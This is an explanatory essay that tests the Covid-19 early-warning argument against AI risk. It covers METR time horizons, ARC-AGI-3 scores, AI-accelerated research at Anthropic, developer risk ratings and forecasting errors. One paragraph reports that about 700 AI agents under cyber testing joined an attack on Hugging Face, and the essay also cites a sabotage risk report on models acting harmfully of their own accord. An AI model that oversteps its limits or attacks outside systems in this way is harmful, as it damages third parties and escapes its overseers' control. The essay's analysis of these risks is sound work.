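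Toh, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making*, found the same pattern in simulations based on Chicago. Their trend rule raised an alarm when R, estimated from hospital admissions, stayed above 1.05 for five days. Their level rule raised one when Covid-19 patients occupied more than 152 hospital beds per million people for three days. Transmission rose 50 days into each simulation, and any earlier alarm counted as false.

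The trend rule gave a false alarm in 17 to 18 percent of simulations for a city of 2.5 million, but in only 1 to 2 percent for a city of 5 million, which had twice as many admissions. The level rule gave no false alarms but was the last to sound. Despite its false alarms, the trend rule prevented about 10 deaths in the smaller city for each extra day of restrictions when transmission rose mildly, and 36 when it rose strongly. Some of this advantage comes from the data rather than the rule, since admissions rise before beds fill up.

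Toh and colleagues warn that indicators with fewer than about 50 cases a day may be too noisy to guide decisions. Better data helped more than a stricter rule would have. When testing sites recorded at least 20 percent of people with new mild symptoms, a trend alarm based on those records sounded about six days earlier after a moderate or strong rise than one based on admissions, and it gave fewer false alarms. Combining indicators can also reduce false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* found that, for Covid-19 in US counties, a simple method produced 617 false alarms, or 1.7 for every outbreak, while one that combined several data sources produced 110.

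When counts are small, a city can still use the trend to trigger cheap, reversible steps, such as more testing, and keep a level threshold for closing businesses. That threshold has to allow for the fastest growth the city considers plausible, because the trend estimate may not reveal faster growth in time.

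## The same argument applied to artificial intelligence

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence compare the present with the weeks before Covid-19 spread around the world. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, did so in a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he likened talk of an AI bubble to early 2020, when politicians and journalists missed what the growth in cases had already made obvious. He projected existing trends and predicted that AI systems would be able to work alone for an eight-hour day by mid-2026.

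The entrepreneur Matt Shumer brought the comparison to a much larger audience in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). He thinks AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. His evidence comes mostly from his own job, where he describes an app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. He mainly expects harm from the loss of office jobs. Other people who use the argument fear cyberattacks, or AI systems that nobody can control.

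The argument has three premises:

- AI capability is growing fast;
- harm follows capability;
- institutions react slowly.

If all three premises are true, the small amount of harm so far is a poor guide to the next few years. The second premise needs little defence in an epidemic, because ten times as many infections will cause roughly ten times as many deaths. For AI, nobody has established how much more harm to expect from a given rise in test scores.

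### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works.

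According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this horizon was 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On that measure, Schrittwieser's forecast came true early. But the 95 percent ranges overlap, at 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. At 80 percent success, the horizon was much shorter and grew more slowly, from 49 to 70 minutes.

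The estimated growth rate also depends on which tasks METR uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which raises the implied yearly growth in time horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A critical post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' time horizons fell in 2025.

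By February 2026, even the larger set of tasks was nearly too easy for AI systems, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). In May, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. For the next six months, the chart could not reliably show further progress.

On 20 November METR published new results, based on evaluations of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon, the length of task AI can finish, doubles every 3.6 months. Some of the new tasks require judgement, and the models did much worse on those. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom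 America, 2026) reports that when the models designed tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

Another widely used measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of many tests into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and Astra at 167 in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The leading score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year since 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. By that rule, the 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra corresponds to 3.4 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.8 months.

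The same progress therefore looks steady on one scale and exponential on the other. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither scale measures capability itself, because nobody knows whether equal steps on either scale are equal improvements. This weakens the analogy with epidemics. Two hundred infections are twice as many as a hundred, but doubling a system's horizon from one hour to two does not double its capability in any sense that could be used to calculate the harm.

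### From half a percent to 63 percent

A low score can also be a poor predictor of the next one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules players have to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's publication *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30 percent in July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September.

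A simple model shows how this can happen without a sudden leap in ability. Suppose a puzzle takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If a system gets each step right with probability s, it solves the puzzle with probability

s⁵⁰

A system that is 90 percent reliable per step solves 0.5 percent of puzzles. At 97.6 percent it solves 30 percent, and at 99.1 percent it solves 64 percent. ARC-AGI-3 has a more complicated scoring method, but on any test that requires many correct steps in a row, the score can stay almost flat while the underlying skill improves a great deal.

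A near-zero score does not mean a jump is coming, either. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by François Chollet, who created the test, reports that the best general-purpose language models went from 0 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI in 2020 to only 5 percent in 2024. Someone who saw 0.5 percent in March 2026 could not have told from that score alone whether the next big rise was six months or four years away.

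A benchmark, as researchers call such a standard test, also does not measure danger, because solving puzzles harms nobody. Even the capability it measures depends on how people set the system up. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it also scored 99.9 percent with different supporting software. To judge danger, people would also need to know who can use a system, what safeguards limit it and how well its possible targets can defend themselves.

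### Benchmarks and real work

Naam thinks the benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI systems can do in practice. Using data OpenAI and Google released about their internal work, he estimates that the 80 percent horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trends predicted.

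OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more favourable impression of the same kind of work. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that its AI agents completed on their own doubled for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and almost tripled for longer ones. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a rough idea of the two horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
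|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are extrapolated from two points per month, so they could easily be wrong. But they suggest that Naam and OpenAI may both be right. Agents became much better at completing long tasks some of the time, with a doubling time of around five months, and only slightly better at completing short ones reliably.

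The relevant horizon depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace staff needs high reliability, but an attacker may not if failed attempts have few consequences. If each attempt has a 35 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against sudden mass unemployment than against serious cyberattacks.

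### When AI speeds up AI research

AI systems help researchers build better AI systems. If that help is large enough, progress will speed up, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time will be too low.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain. Doubling the pace greatly changes a forecast. A quantity expected to double three times in a year, growing 8-fold, would instead double six times and grow 64-fold.

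There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain much of it.

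Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The published estimates also lagged behind Anthropic's latest work. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with one recent model and about 1.7 times with another. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. People who judge the trend only by public models see it late, like people who follow published case counts.

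### What developers' risk ratings cover

AI companies rate the danger from their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" cyber capability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI first treated a new model as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

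The February rating could have been correct for GPT-5.3-Codex and still have been a bad forecast for September, because Astra is a different model. Anthropic's ratings have the same limit. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company judged the risk that the models it had deployed by summer 2025 would take harmful actions of their own accord to be very low but not quite negligible. A "low" rating for one model does not cover its successors unless the developer explicitly includes them.

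These ratings also measure different things. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's sabotage rating describes how likely harm is, given the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows why a single label would be misleading. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

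A higher capability rating does not necessarily mean more harm. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber abilities, and if such limits work, the danger to the public could stay the same or even fall. But they do not always work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident is direct evidence that capable systems can cause harm outside a test, but it cannot show how quickly such harm is growing.

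A reassuring test result can cover later models if developers test often and leave a safety margin. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required new tests whenever effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold. The company aimed to set the warning level at one-sixth of the effective compute at which models would become dangerous. If a model was just under the warning level at one test, its successor could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

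This works only if danger rises predictably with effective compute. If a capability can jump the way ARC-AGI-3 scores did, a safety margin measured in compute may be much smaller than it looks. Companies can also change their rules, as Anthropic did when it replaced this policy with a substantially different one in February 2026.

### Where the comparison with Covid breaks down

Several critics reject the comparison with Covid. Pavón points out in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, while AI's spread depends on markets, regulation and companies' purchasing decisions. Coogan argues in *AI Is Not Covid* that anyone could catch the virus, but AI will affect a software engineer long before a surgeon. He expects a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks that give society time to adjust.

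Evidence on adoption is a good reason to doubt Shumer's prediction of widespread disruption to office jobs within one to five years. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 56 percent of companies investing in AI saw no return, and estimates that even leading companies need 18 to 36 months to change how they work.

Slow institutions are less reassuring for other dangers, because the habits and procedures that delay adoption also delay regulation and better security, and criminals who use AI do not need their victims to adopt it. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's horizon would grow about 18-fold during an 18-month response, though harm might grow by much less, or by more.

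Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, object to the comparison for a different reason. They agree that AI is advancing quickly but see it mainly as a tool that gives ordinary people new opportunities. In their view, comparing it with a deadly pandemic spreads fear, discourages people from using it and pushes legislators towards restrictions. They are right that false alarms do harm, partly because the restrictions block whatever benefits people would otherwise have had. That affects how much evidence people should want before acting, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

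In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that the time a task takes people is a poor measure of how difficult it is for a machine, so a line through such times has no clear meaning. METR partly agrees. It expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, but it has found similar exponential trends in several fields. The objection counts more against predictions about all intellectual work than against predictions about programming.

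The growth must also end at some point, because chips, electricity and data are limited. Coogan estimates that energy use for AI could grow by a factor of about a million billion before reaching a physical limit. That limit is too distant to matter here, but nearer ones could matter a great deal. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of major obstacles in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

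Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that knowing a curve must bend is not enough to predict when it will. United Nations forecasters, for instance, repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. METR has not fitted an S-curve to its data because tiny differences in the early points would produce very different estimates of the ceiling, as they do in epidemics.

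### Forecasters' mistakes in both directions

People who forecast AI progress have often underestimated it. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025, as the institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

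More recent forecasts have had similar problems. Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected that by 2028 AI systems could handle tasks of more than seven minutes without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. According to thezvi, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

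But some forecasts have been too aggressive. Naam notes that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, had AI systems completing software tasks several months long by about now, compared with about a week in METR's latest results. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have also moved back their median date for a general AI system, from 2031 in December 2024, as Benjamin Todd reported in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), to October 2032 by July 2026. Their question includes physical skills such as assembling a model car, which may explain why rapid progress in software did not bring the date forward.

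METR's report on Anthropic has since made several prominent forecasters more worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of a government, within six months. The magazine adds that most people in the field who fear such disasters expect them to be years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger at thezvi takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 seriously but warns against treating it as the expected outcome. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

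### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do while experts disagree this much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about the risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

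Officials faced a similar choice in early 2020, but waiting helped them more because they could see within weeks whether cases were rising. With AI, companies hold much of the best evidence and decide what to publish. Mother Jones reports that access for outside investigators such as METR also depends mostly on company policy. Another year of waiting might therefore not bring much more public evidence.

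Better disclosure would help whether or not the alarm is justified. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks superintelligence could come very soon, and Naam, who thinks the alarming charts are wrong, both want far more concrete evidence made public. OpenAI says that governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Such a rule would make companies give up some confidentiality, but governments could repeal it later if progress slowed.
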